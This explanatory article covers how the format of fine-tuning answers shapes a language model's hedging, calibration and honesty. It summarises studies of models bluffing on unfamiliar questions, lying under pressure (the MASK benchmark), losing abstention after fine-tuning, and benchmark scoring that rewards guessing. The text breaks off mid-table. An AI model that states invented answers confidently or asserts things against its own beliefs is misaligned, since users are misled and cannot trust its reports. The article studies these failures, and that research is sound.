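# How the format of training answers affects a language model's hedging, calibration and honesty

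## Answer formats, hedging, calibration and honesty defined

Large language models are neural networks that predict text. To turn one into a chat assistant, developers train it further on example answers, which may be a single word, a full sentence, several paragraphs, a page of reasoning that ends in a number, or an admission of ignorance. The format of these answers affects how long the model's replies are. It may also affect whether its replies express doubt, whether its confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it reports what it has grounds to believe. A common view is that training on terse single answers makes models overconfident. Testing this view against experiments requires separate terms, because "overconfident" can describe the wording of a reply, a percentage written in the reply, or the probabilities behind it.

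### How a chat model learns to answer

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages, explains that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model answer. Developers collect prompts and pair each with a good response. That response is the target: the text the model learns to reproduce, token by token. Formally, as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) sets out, SFT minimises the negative log-likelihood of the targets. For a prompt x and a target made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the loss is

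−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Suppose the target is "1903", treated as a single token for simplicity, and the model currently gives it a probability of 40%. The loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. At 60% the loss would be 0.51, so training pushes the probability up. If the target had been "Probably 1903", training would have pushed up the probability of "Probably" in the same way, because the loss has no separate terms for facts and for how they are expressed.

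The next stage is preference training, in which people or other models judge which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements and then train the chat model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarises it, skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs no example answers. The model attempts a task, and a program checks whether the sum is right or the code passes its tests.

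*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such pipeline with all of its data. The team pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then added 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle. From the same base they built a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly and more briefly. For Instruct they adjusted the lengths of the preference data to encourage concision. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days spent on the larger Think model. The stages overlap, though. The team had already mixed instructions and reasoning traces into the 100 billion tokens that precede SFT, so a "base model" may have been trained on answer formats before anyone fine-tunes it.

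### One question, several formats

Suppose a model is asked "In which year did the first Tour de France take place?" and assigns 40% probability to 1903, the right answer, 25% to 1904, 20% to 1901, and the remaining 15% across other years. The table shows how the target answer might look in each format, and how much of that distribution a reader could recover from one reply if the model filled in the format accurately.

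| Format | Example | What a reader of one reply can recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terse | 1903 | The leading answer |
| Full sentence | The first Tour de France took place in 1903. | The leading answer |
| Long-form | The first Tour de France ran in July 1903, in six stages. Maurice Garin won it. | The leading answer, plus three more claims (the month, the number of stages, the winner), each with a hidden distribution of its own |
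| Chain-of-thought (CoT) | The newspaper L'Auto founded the race to raise its sales. The paper first appeared in 1900 and the race came about three years later, so the answer is 1903. | The leading answer and a route to it; a rival year only if the reasoning mentions one |
| Hedged | I think it was 1903, but I'm not sure. | That doubt exists, without its size or the rivals |
| Stated confidence | 1903 (40% confident) | The share of the leading answer, without the rivals |
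| Stated distribution | Most likely 1903 (40%), but possibly 1904 (25%) or 1901 (20%) | Nearly everything |
| Abstaining | I don't know. | That no answer has strong support, but not that 1903 leads |

Text can describe a model's distribution over answers, the richest of these formats, but prompting a model for such a description rarely produces an accurate one. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*. They took a fresh answer from the model, hid one word, and asked a judge model to guess it, once using the model's summary of its own possible answers and once using 50 answers sampled from it. The closer the two sets of guesses, the more faithful the summary. With Qwen2.5 72B, an open model, the single most probable answer left out real alternatives on 46% of questions. When the model was asked to reason about the possibilities and then summarise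 them, its summary offered several answers on 36% of questions where the samples contained only one. Drawing 10 or 20 samples first and summarising those worked better for nearly every model they tried.

### Three places where confidence can sit

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signals that people loosely call a model's confidence.

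Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For an answer of several tokens, it is the product of their probabilities, which researchers often rescale for length because a longer answer multiplies more numbers below one. Token confidence is easy to interpret in the terse format. If the model gives "1903" a probability of 40%, about 40 of 100 sampled replies will be "1903". It is harder to interpret when answers are sentences. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one string understates the model's confidence in Paris. The usual remedy is semantic confidence, the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer, whatever the wording. Semantic confidence is also needed for CoT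 answers, because once the model has reasoned that the date is "about three years later" than 1900, it may be nearly certain of the token "1903", even if its reasoning in the next sample would lead to 1904.

Verbalised confidence is a number or phrase in the output that states how sure the model is, as in "I am 80% sure".

Hedging is ordinary wording that marks doubt, such as "I think", "might", "probably" or "I could be mistaken". Strengtheners, such as "definitely" or "I'm sure", do the opposite. Hedges have rough numerical meanings, which *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes from a meta-analysis of how people read 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". Most sentences contain neither hedges nor strengtheners, and readers tend to take an unhedged statement as certain.

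These signals can disagree. The invented model above could write "1903, 95% sure" while its samples split four ways. The reverse also happens. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1, when asked how to bring on a stuck sneeze, gave the same correct answer across samples but hedged it with "I think" and "not completely confident".

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches the model's accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. The standard measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and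 a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a model gives five answers with 90% confidence and gets four right, then gives five with 60% confidence and gets two right. Accuracy is 80% in the 90% bin, a gap of 0.10, and 40% in the 60% bin, a gap of 0.20. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for a total of 0.85. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36, for a total of 1.40. The Brier score is the average over all ten answers, 2.25 / 10 = 0.225.

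Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The ten answers contain six right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

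The next table keeps the six right and four wrong answers and changes only the confidence attached to them.

| Confidence attached | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five at 90% (four right), five at 60% (two right) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| All ten at 60% | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| The six right at 95%, the four wrong at 90% | 0.39 | 0.326 | 1.00 |

A model that attaches 60% to everything has perfect calibration and cannot tell a user which answers to check. A model that puts right answers at 95% and wrong ones at 90% ranks them perfectly, yet anyone who took its 90% at face value would be wrong every time. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model can push ECE towards zero just by predicting its overall accuracy, whereas the Brier score is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. (ECE also depends on the bins. With five bins instead of ten,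 the answers at 95% and 90% fall together and the 0.39 becomes 0.33.)

The difference matters in practice. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report that published AUROC values on realistic factual questions range from 0.70 to 0.85. They simulate a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers would also mean withholding 52% of its correct answers.

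These measures also show how much the signals disagree. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared the stated probability and token probability of the same fixed answers, using five open chat models and four question sets. Stated confidence had the worse ECE, 0.43 against about 0.31. Which signal ranked the answers better depended on the prompt used when measuring token probability. After the bare question, token probability had an AUROC of 0.57, below the 0.70 of stated confidence, but after the prompt that had produced the answer, its AUROC was 0.76. The average token probability also rose from 0.15 to 0.73. A claim that training raised or lowered "the model's confidence" therefore means little unless the prompt is specified. The gap between the signals also varies by language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which used a multiple-choice exam, the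 two signals had about equal ECE in English, but stated confidence had a clearly worse ECE in African languages (0.56 against 0.43).

Unprompted hedging looks weaker than either. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions and coded the wording of the replies. Each question had a clear version and one with a key detail missing. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so hedging identified errors with an AUROC of only 0.56. The unhedged errors were mostly plain or mildly qualified statements, and hardly any contained a strengthener. The system prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have suppressed some hedges.

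### Honesty, accuracy and refusal

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the field's many definitions of honesty to two requirements, self-knowledge and self-expression. Self-knowledge is having a signal of what one knows and does not know, and self-expression is reporting that signal faithfully. This division is useful for studying answer formats because training could damage either one and leave the other intact.

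The second requirement can be scored by comparing how decisive the model's wording is with how confident the model is internally. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) introduced this comparison, and *MetaFaith* (2025) applies it claim by claim, where the score is 1 minus the average gap between the two. For example, a hypothetical model replies, "The Tour de France is a bicycle race that first took place in 1903." It words both claims decisively, but it is practically certain that the Tour is a bicycle race and only 40% confident of the date, so the gaps are 0 and 0.6 and the score is 0.7. If the model had written "perhaps in 1903", and readers took "perhaps" to mean 40% confidence, the score would be 1.

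That calculation doesn't use the correct year of the Tour, so honesty and accuracy are separate properties. If nearly all of a model's samples give 1904 and it outputs "I'm fairly sure it was 1904", the answer is wrong but honest. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes". The model with 40% on 1903 that outputs "It was certainly 1903" gives the right year but expresses more certainty than that probability supports.

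Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate honesty from accuracy experimentally. They first put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, then ask it about the same fact neutrally, several times, to establish its belief. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) and honesty fell (−0.60). However, their test is designed to detect lying under pressure. When a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, they record no belief and therefore no lie, so a confident guess like the one in the Tour de France example can go uncounted, and damage from answer formats would show up mainly in such guesses.

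Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, for instance with "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to unanswerable questions, questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and requests that conflict with human values. Only abstention for lack of an answer concerns honesty about knowledge. A model that declines to explain how to break into a car may be 99% confident in its method. Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models makes the same distinction. Honesty there covers the model's own assertions and includes conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. Harmful requests fall under harm avoidance, and the guidance allows the model to withhold information without being dishonest. Saying "I don't know" to a question the model would have answered correctly is over-refusal. If the model's own signal for the answer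 was strong, over-refusal misreports that signal, just as a bluff does.

### The claim, taken apart

The view that terse answers make models overconfident rests on three premises:

1. Targets without hedges produce outputs without hedges.
2. Training on such targets also damages confidence itself, so that token or semantic confidence rises above accuracy or stops separating right answers from wrong ones.
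3. Other formats avoid the damage.

The premise about wording is plausible from the SFT loss alone, which rewards the model for matching the style of its targets as well as their content. The premise about damage does not follow from it, because a model could output only bare years and still produce "1903" in 40 of 100 samples, as it did before training. No single reply would show the model's uncertainty, but anyone could measure it by sampling repeatedly or reading the probabilities. Teaching the model to hedge would then mean connecting words to a signal it already has. If training has destroyed that signal, the model has nothing to base new hedges on.

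The comparison with other formats is the hardest premise to test, because a dataset of long answers usually differs from a terse one in its questions, authors and facts as well as its length. The claim also tends to conflate brevity with a lack of hedging. "Probably 1903" is terse but hedged, while the full-sentence, long-form and CoT examples in the first table are longer and contain no hedges.

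## What single-answer training teaches a model to say when it does not know

The premise about wording is that a model trained on answers without hedges will also answer without hedges. This is easiest to test on questions the model cannot answer, because it has no fact to reproduce and its reply shows what training has taught it to output instead.

### Why the loss favours a definite guess

Call a training question unfamiliar if the pretrained model does not reliably know its answer. Suppose a dataset contains many such questions and the model cannot tell them apart. It must then give all of them the same probability distribution over replies, P. If q(y) is the share of their targets that read y, the average loss is

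−Σ q(y) log P(y) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ P)

The entropy H(q) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from q. It is never negative and is zero only when P equals q, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mix of targets exactly.

If every training target is a definite answer, "I don't know" has zero probability in the data, and any probability the model gives it raises the loss. When the model doesn't know the answer, the best it can do is guess among the kinds of answer in the data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) call this an intelligent "blind guess" and hypothesize that models fall back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

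Suppose the dataset has 1,000 unfamiliar questions, each asking who did some obscure thing. For 300 of them the target is "I don't know", and the other 700 targets are 700 different names. The average loss is lowest, at 5.20, when the model puts 30% probability on "I don't know" and 0.1% on each name. If the names share the remaining probability equally, raising "I don't know" to 60% increases the loss to 5.38, and lowering it to 10% increases the loss to 5.35.

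Whether the model seems to bluff or to admit ignorance then depends on how the developer draws replies from this distribution. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities produces a name seven times in ten. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, prints "I don't know" nearly every time, because no name has a probability close to 30%. Without the 300 "I don't know" targets in the training data, greedy decoding prints a name every time, even though the model assigns that name a probability of only about one in 700.

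(Greedy decoding compares tokens, not whole replies, so "I" has to beat the commonest first token among the answers. Against scattered names it wins easily. If the questions asked for years, most targets might begin with the same digit, and greedy decoding would print a year.)

The calculation assumes that the model can't tell unfamiliar questions apart, but a real model can do so to some extent and adjust its guesses. For example, "who" calls for a person, and a French-looking village name makes a French province more likely. The calculation also assumes that the model has some signal that separates unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. Without one, the 30% would spread to questions it can answer. Finally, the calculation assumes that training reaches the lowest loss without memorising individual answers. A short training run leaves "I don't know" with some of its earlier probability,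 and a long one can teach the model the 700 names, which causes other problems.

Even in the idealised case, single-answer training damages the model's wording. A model trained only on scattered names gives a name with no sign of doubt, even though it correctly assigns that name a tiny token probability.

### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, by changing the training answers for unfamiliar questions and keeping the rest of the training the same. To identify unfamiliar questions, they showed the base model a few solved examples followed by each question. On TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions, they sampled 12 replies to each question and counted it as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they counted a question as unfamiliar if the model gave the right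 letter a probability below about 70%.

For MMLU they trained two models. The first model's targets were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second model's targets were spread evenly for familiar questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C. A preference for B and C has nothing to do with the subject of any question, so the second model can only have learned it from the unfamiliar targets.

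The TriviaQA experiment bears more directly on "I don't know". It used three datasets.

| Targets for familiar questions | Targets for unfamiliar questions | Replies as test questions became less familiar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answer | True answer | More and more wrong answers |
| True answer | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
| True answer or "I don't know", at random | True answer or "I don't know", at random | No change in the mix |

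The second and third datasets contained the same proportion of "I don't know" targets, but only the model trained on the second abstained selectively. For a model to learn selective abstention, these targets have to be paired with the questions it cannot answer.

The answers in all three datasets were also short. The model that abstained was trained on answers as short as those used to train the first model, which bluffed, so brevity cannot explain the difference. Longer answers did not prevent bluffing either. Kang and colleagues trained the same base model to write biographies and plot summaries, using the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles as targets. As the subjects became more obscure, the model kept giving about the same amount of detail, but more of it was false. For example, it said the puppet series *Sam and Friends* was about a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy.

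They reduced such inventions with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that gave points for true facts and subtracted more for false ones. They trained the reward model on samples from the same base model. Claims about obscure subjects in those samples were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The share of true facts rose from 47% to 64% in biographies and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries, and replies about obscure subjects became vaguer.

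These experiments used one small, old model, tuned for one narrow task at a time. Kang and colleagues also point out that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. A model that gets an answer right in four samples out of ten has more relevant information than one that is guessing blindly.

### New facts and lost facts

Training on a definite answer to an unfamiliar question also teaches the model a new fact, which can do a different kind of harm. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google model that is also no longer current. Their questions came from Wikidata, a database of facts, and could be answered in a word or short phrase. They called a fact unknown if the base model never produced it under ten different prompts, in either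 greedy or sampled replies. They then trained the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and measured its accuracy on separate questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at its best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy had fallen in proportion to their share. A linear fit summarises the pattern:

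accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. After 50 passes through a dataset of only unknown facts, it correctly answered 55.8% of the questions that the base model had always got right, compared with 98.4% after 50 passes through well-known facts. Both datasets gave short, definite answers, so the format cannot explain the gap.

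Gekhman and colleagues also took a training dataset in which the model knew half the answers and replaced the answers it didn't know with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model trained on the original data answered every question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to 36%, so the model was abstaining on some questions it could have answered.

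They interpret the fall in accuracy as imitation, meaning that a model trained to give answers it has no grounds for goes on to do so elsewhere. They found a similar pattern on types of question absent from the training data, which supports this interpretation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises related evidence from Sun and colleagues (2025) that, after a model learns new facts, the answers it learned become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

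Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later cast doubt on that reading in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the effect on newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. There was no such fall when the training data contained only known facts.

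The researchers then invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, training on the name-like ones lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on the identifiers lowered it by at most 4. The model learned definite answers for all the places, so both kinds should have caused similar damage if the cause was imitating groundless answers. Partly scrambled names fell in between. With 10,000 places, the loss rose from 2.1 points for identifiers to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names became more like real ones.

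Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is the main cause. The model stores facts about similar names in overlapping representations, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. This explains the loss of known facts better than imitation does, but it does not rule imitation out, since a model can easily tell an identifier from a city and could learn to guess only about identifiers. It also does not contradict the result from Kang and colleagues, who measured replies to questions the model could not answer, while Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy on facts the model had known.

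### Chat models that stop abstaining

Most fine-tuning today starts from a chat model that already abstains on some questions, so a more current test is whether training on definite answers removes that behaviour. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) checked that Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct both abstained on unknown facts, then fine-tuned them on new facts. Two of the datasets were fictional, and one was news from the first half of 2025. They then asked the models about other things they could not have learned. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, neither model abstained on any of these questions, whichever dataset it was trained on. Human judges agreed with the automatic count.

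In one example, the question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but he died after Llama's training data ends. The original model replied that it was not aware of any such announcement and asked for more context, while the fine-tuned model replied, "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

The method that gives *SEAT* its name prevents most of this. It updates only a small part of the weights and adds a second loss term, which penalises any departure from the original model's output on copies of the training questions where an invented subject replaces the real one. Human judges found that the models' answers acknowledged ignorance in at least 95% of cases, and the models still learned the new facts almost perfectly. Like the second TriviaQA dataset, the added term specifies what the model should output when the subject is unfamiliar.

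In this experiment the models received new facts and definite answers together, so either could have caused the loss of abstention. *Know the Unknown* (Li, Tang and Yang, 2024) comes closer to separating the two, because it gave the model a passage with each question and required it to abstain when the passage lacked the answer. Llama 2 7B Chat handled 58.3% of these unanswerable questions correctly. Training it to recognise insufficient passages raised this to 84.4%, but further training on HotpotQA, where every question has a definite answer supported by its passages, lowered it to 20.9%. Because the passages supply the facts, this drop is more likely to come from imitating data in which every question has an answer than from interference between stored facts.

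The same model did better when the prompt told it to answer and then say whether the passage was sufficient. It flagged 66.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 29.5% for the original chat model. The model had therefore kept some ability to recognise a missing answer, though it rarely used it.

### Copying the form of the answers

Fine-tuning also makes models copy the form of their training answers in ways unrelated to ignorance. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, compared fine-tuned models with their base models. They generated a reply with the fine-tuned model, fed each partial reply to the base model, and measured how much the two models' next-token predictions differed.

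With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the fine-tuned model's predictions diverged from the base model's mostly in the first 5% of each sentence's tokens, and the divergence then dropped sharply. The fine-tuned model had learned how to open a sentence, and the rest followed the base model. Training all the weights changed the predictions throughout the sentence and led to more errors. The wrong tokens often came from training examples about similar concepts, which fits the interference that Kaplan and colleagues later found.

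Hedges such as "I think" and "I'm not sure" also usually come in the opening, so even light fine-tuning on unhedged answers acts most strongly where a hedge would go. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure hedging, however.

InstructBLIP, which answers questions about images, is a cruder example of a model copying the form of its training answers. It was trained on a mixture of conversations and datasets with very short answers. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that it replied "yes" when shown a picture and asked, "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail."

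Liu and colleagues give two reasons why InstructBLIP did not adjust the length of its replies to the request. The prompts in its short-answer training examples contained only a question after "Q:" and a space after "A:", with no indication of the desired length. Its training also changed only the component that connects the image to the language model, and that component may lack the capacity to control reply length. For their own model, LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues trained the language model as well, and ended each short-answer question with "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." They report that the model then adjusted the length of its replies to the request.

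The derivation would predict this. A model reproduces the mix of targets for inputs it cannot tell apart, and the added instruction distinguishes those inputs, so the model learns to associate terse replies with requests for them. The published scores support only part of the claim. In a version of LLaVA trained with short-answer data, adding the instruction raised the score on a test of yes/no questions from 1197 to 1324, while the score on a test of natural conversation fell from 27.7 to 26.3. The instruction clearly helped with short answers, but these scores do not show that it improved long ones, and neither test measured whether it preserves hedges or abstentions.

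### Scoring that gives a blank and an error the same zero

One explanation for guessing is that models imitate the answers they were trained on. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer another in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. In the Tour de France example, where the model assigns 40% to 1903, answering 1903 earns 0.4 points on average. Even a name with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right earns 0.001. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

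Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.5, an error loses one point, so answering "1903" with a 40% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the model should abstain. An error loses three points at a threshold of 0.75 (the paper prints two, apparently by mistake) and nine at 0.9.

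Kang and colleagues had already run a version of this test with reinforcement learning. In one condition, a right answer earned 2 points, and an error or an abstention lost 3. A random guess among four letters then scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining. In the other condition, abstaining scored 0, so answering was better only when the chance of being right was above 60%. As questions became less familiar, models trained under the first rule guessed more and models trained under the second abstained more.

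Both conditions started from models that supervised fine-tuning had taught to abstain 40% or 50% of the time. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies the model produces. If imitating training answers had first made a model stop saying "I don't know", the model might seldom produce that reply, and even a sensible scoring rule would then have few chances to reward it.

Training a model to imitate definite answers removes doubt from its wording, but training it to maximise a right-or-wrong score can also remove doubt from its probabilities. Suppose imitation minimised cross-entropy on a large set of questions like the one about the Tour. The model would keep 40% on 1903 and 25% on 1904, because such answers are right at those rates. Under a right-or-wrong score, moving ten percentage points from 1904 to 1903 raises the expected score by 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.015, and further shifts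 keep raising it until 1903 has all the probability. The model would then answer with complete token confidence and be right 40% of the time.

Imitation and the scoring incentive also respond to different remedies. Using "I don't know" as the target answer in the right places counters imitation, but later training on a right-or-wrong score would teach the model to stop saying it. A scoring rule that penalises errors does not fix a fine-tuning dataset in which every question has an answer. The incentive does not depend on format, since a page of reasoning that ends in a guess gets the same score as the guess alone. Benchmarks can still influence supervised fine-tuning indirectly, when developers choose the data or the stopping point that scores best.

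Both mechanisms can build on guessing that the base model already does. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model will make errors even if its pretraining data contain none. For instance, if a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect such a model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

### Holding the facts fixed and changing only the format

To test the common claim directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same questions and facts, with the answer written as "1903" for one copy, "The first Tour de France took place in 1903" for another and "I think it was 1903" for a third. They could then compare the copies' replies to questions none of them could answer. No such experiment seems to have been published. Kang and colleagues kept the questions fixed but changed the content of the answers, and their biographies differed from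 their trivia in many ways besides length.

The closest study to this question is *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, by Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 18 tasks in two ways, using the same questions and final answers. One version was trained to give only the answer, and the other to give a chain of reasoning first. GPT-3.5 wrote the reasoning, and the researchers kept only chains that reached the correct answer. They measured semantic confidence from ten samples per question.

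On the five tasks where reasoning helped calibration most, mainly mathematical ones, expected calibration error averaged 0.506 for models trained on bare answers and 0.059 for models trained with reasoning. The base model's error was 0.122 when prompted for bare answers, so fine-tuning on bare answers made calibration much worse. These models became poorly calibrated even though, according to the derivation, a terse model can stay calibrated.

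Format is still not the only difference, because a worked solution contains intermediate steps that a bare number lacks. Accuracy on the mathematical tasks also rose by more than 40 points. A model that gives the same answer in most of its samples looks better calibrated when that answer is right more often. Across the tasks, gains in calibration and gains in accuracy had a correlation of 0.97. Reasoning improved calibration on 12 of the 18 tasks and lowered accuracy on 11. Zhu and colleagues did not measure hedging or abstention, so their result is relevant to the premise about confidence but does not test the one about wording.

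## Whether terse fine-tuning removes knowledge of uncertainty or only its expression

A chat model that said "I don't know" before fine-tuning and invents a name afterwards has become less honest, but its replies alone are not enough to tell why. Fine-tuning may have erased the internal signal that separates what the model knows from what it doesn't (a loss of self-knowledge), or the signal may survive but no longer affect the wording (a loss of self-expression).

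### What each explanation predicts

| Test | If self-knowledge is lost | If only self-expression is lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain the model on "I don't know" examples | Recovery is slow, or the model abstains on everything | The model soon abstains on the right questions |
| Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input | The probe cannot separate known from unknown | The probe separates them, and one trained on the original model still works |
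| Compare repeated samples | Wrong answers are as consistent as right ones (AUROC near 0.5) | Wrong answers still vary more than right ones |

A model could also keep information about its uncertainty in its activations while giving the same wrong answer in every sample. A probe would detect this information but repeated sampling would not, so a poor result from sampling does not by itself show that the model has lost its self-knowledge.

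### Fast recovery and stable probes

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, argue that fine-tuning damages only a model's expression of uncertainty. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, whose reference answers are mostly names, dates and other short phrases. They tested it on FalseQA, which mixes valid questions with questions that assume something false, such as "Why did the first Tour de France finish in Tokyo?" Fine-tuning lowered the model's honesty score considerably. They then trained it further with refusal-aware tuning, which uses "I don't know" as the target for questions the model cannot answer, and the score rebounded within 60 gradient updates.

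They also trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of question apart. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model had a high AUROC at every layer. So did probes trained on the original model and applied to the fine-tuned one without retraining, which means that fine-tuning had left the boundary in roughly the same place. The result held with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

### Resetting a fifth of the weights

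If fine-tuning damages only the expression of uncertainty, undoing a small part of the fine-tuning might repair the damage. Shi and colleagues do this in five steps.

1. They score each neuron's importance for honesty (h), using 128 honesty examples, and for the fine-tuning task (t), using 128 task examples. The score is the average squared gradient of the loss, which is large when small changes to the neuron's weights would change the loss a lot.
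2. They rank the neurons in each layer by h × log(h/t) and keep the top half. A neuron with h = 4 and t = 1 gets 4 × ln 4 = 5.5, while one with h = 4 and t = 4 gets 0, so the ranking favours neurons that matter for honesty and little for the task.
3. They measure how far fine-tuning moved these neurons' weights in each layer and keep the 40% of layers with the largest relative change. Half the neurons in 40% of the layers makes 20% of the parameters.
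4. They reset the selected neurons to their weights before fine-tuning.
5. They adjust the reset weights, because the neighbouring neurons keep their fine-tuned values and the two sets no longer fit together. The adjustment brings each layer's output on the honesty examples closer to the original model's output.

The table gives averages over five honesty benchmarks for the model trained on HotpotQA. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, in percentage points. ORPO combines imitation and preference training in one loss.

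| Method | Examples | Minutes | F1 | Refusal gap | HotpotQA accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | – | – | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7 |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 5,000 | 8.8 | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.1 |
| DPO | 5,000 | 42.8 | 71.5 | 37.4 | 29.0 |
| ORPO | 9,000 | 31.0 | 70.3 | 39.9 | 29.6 |
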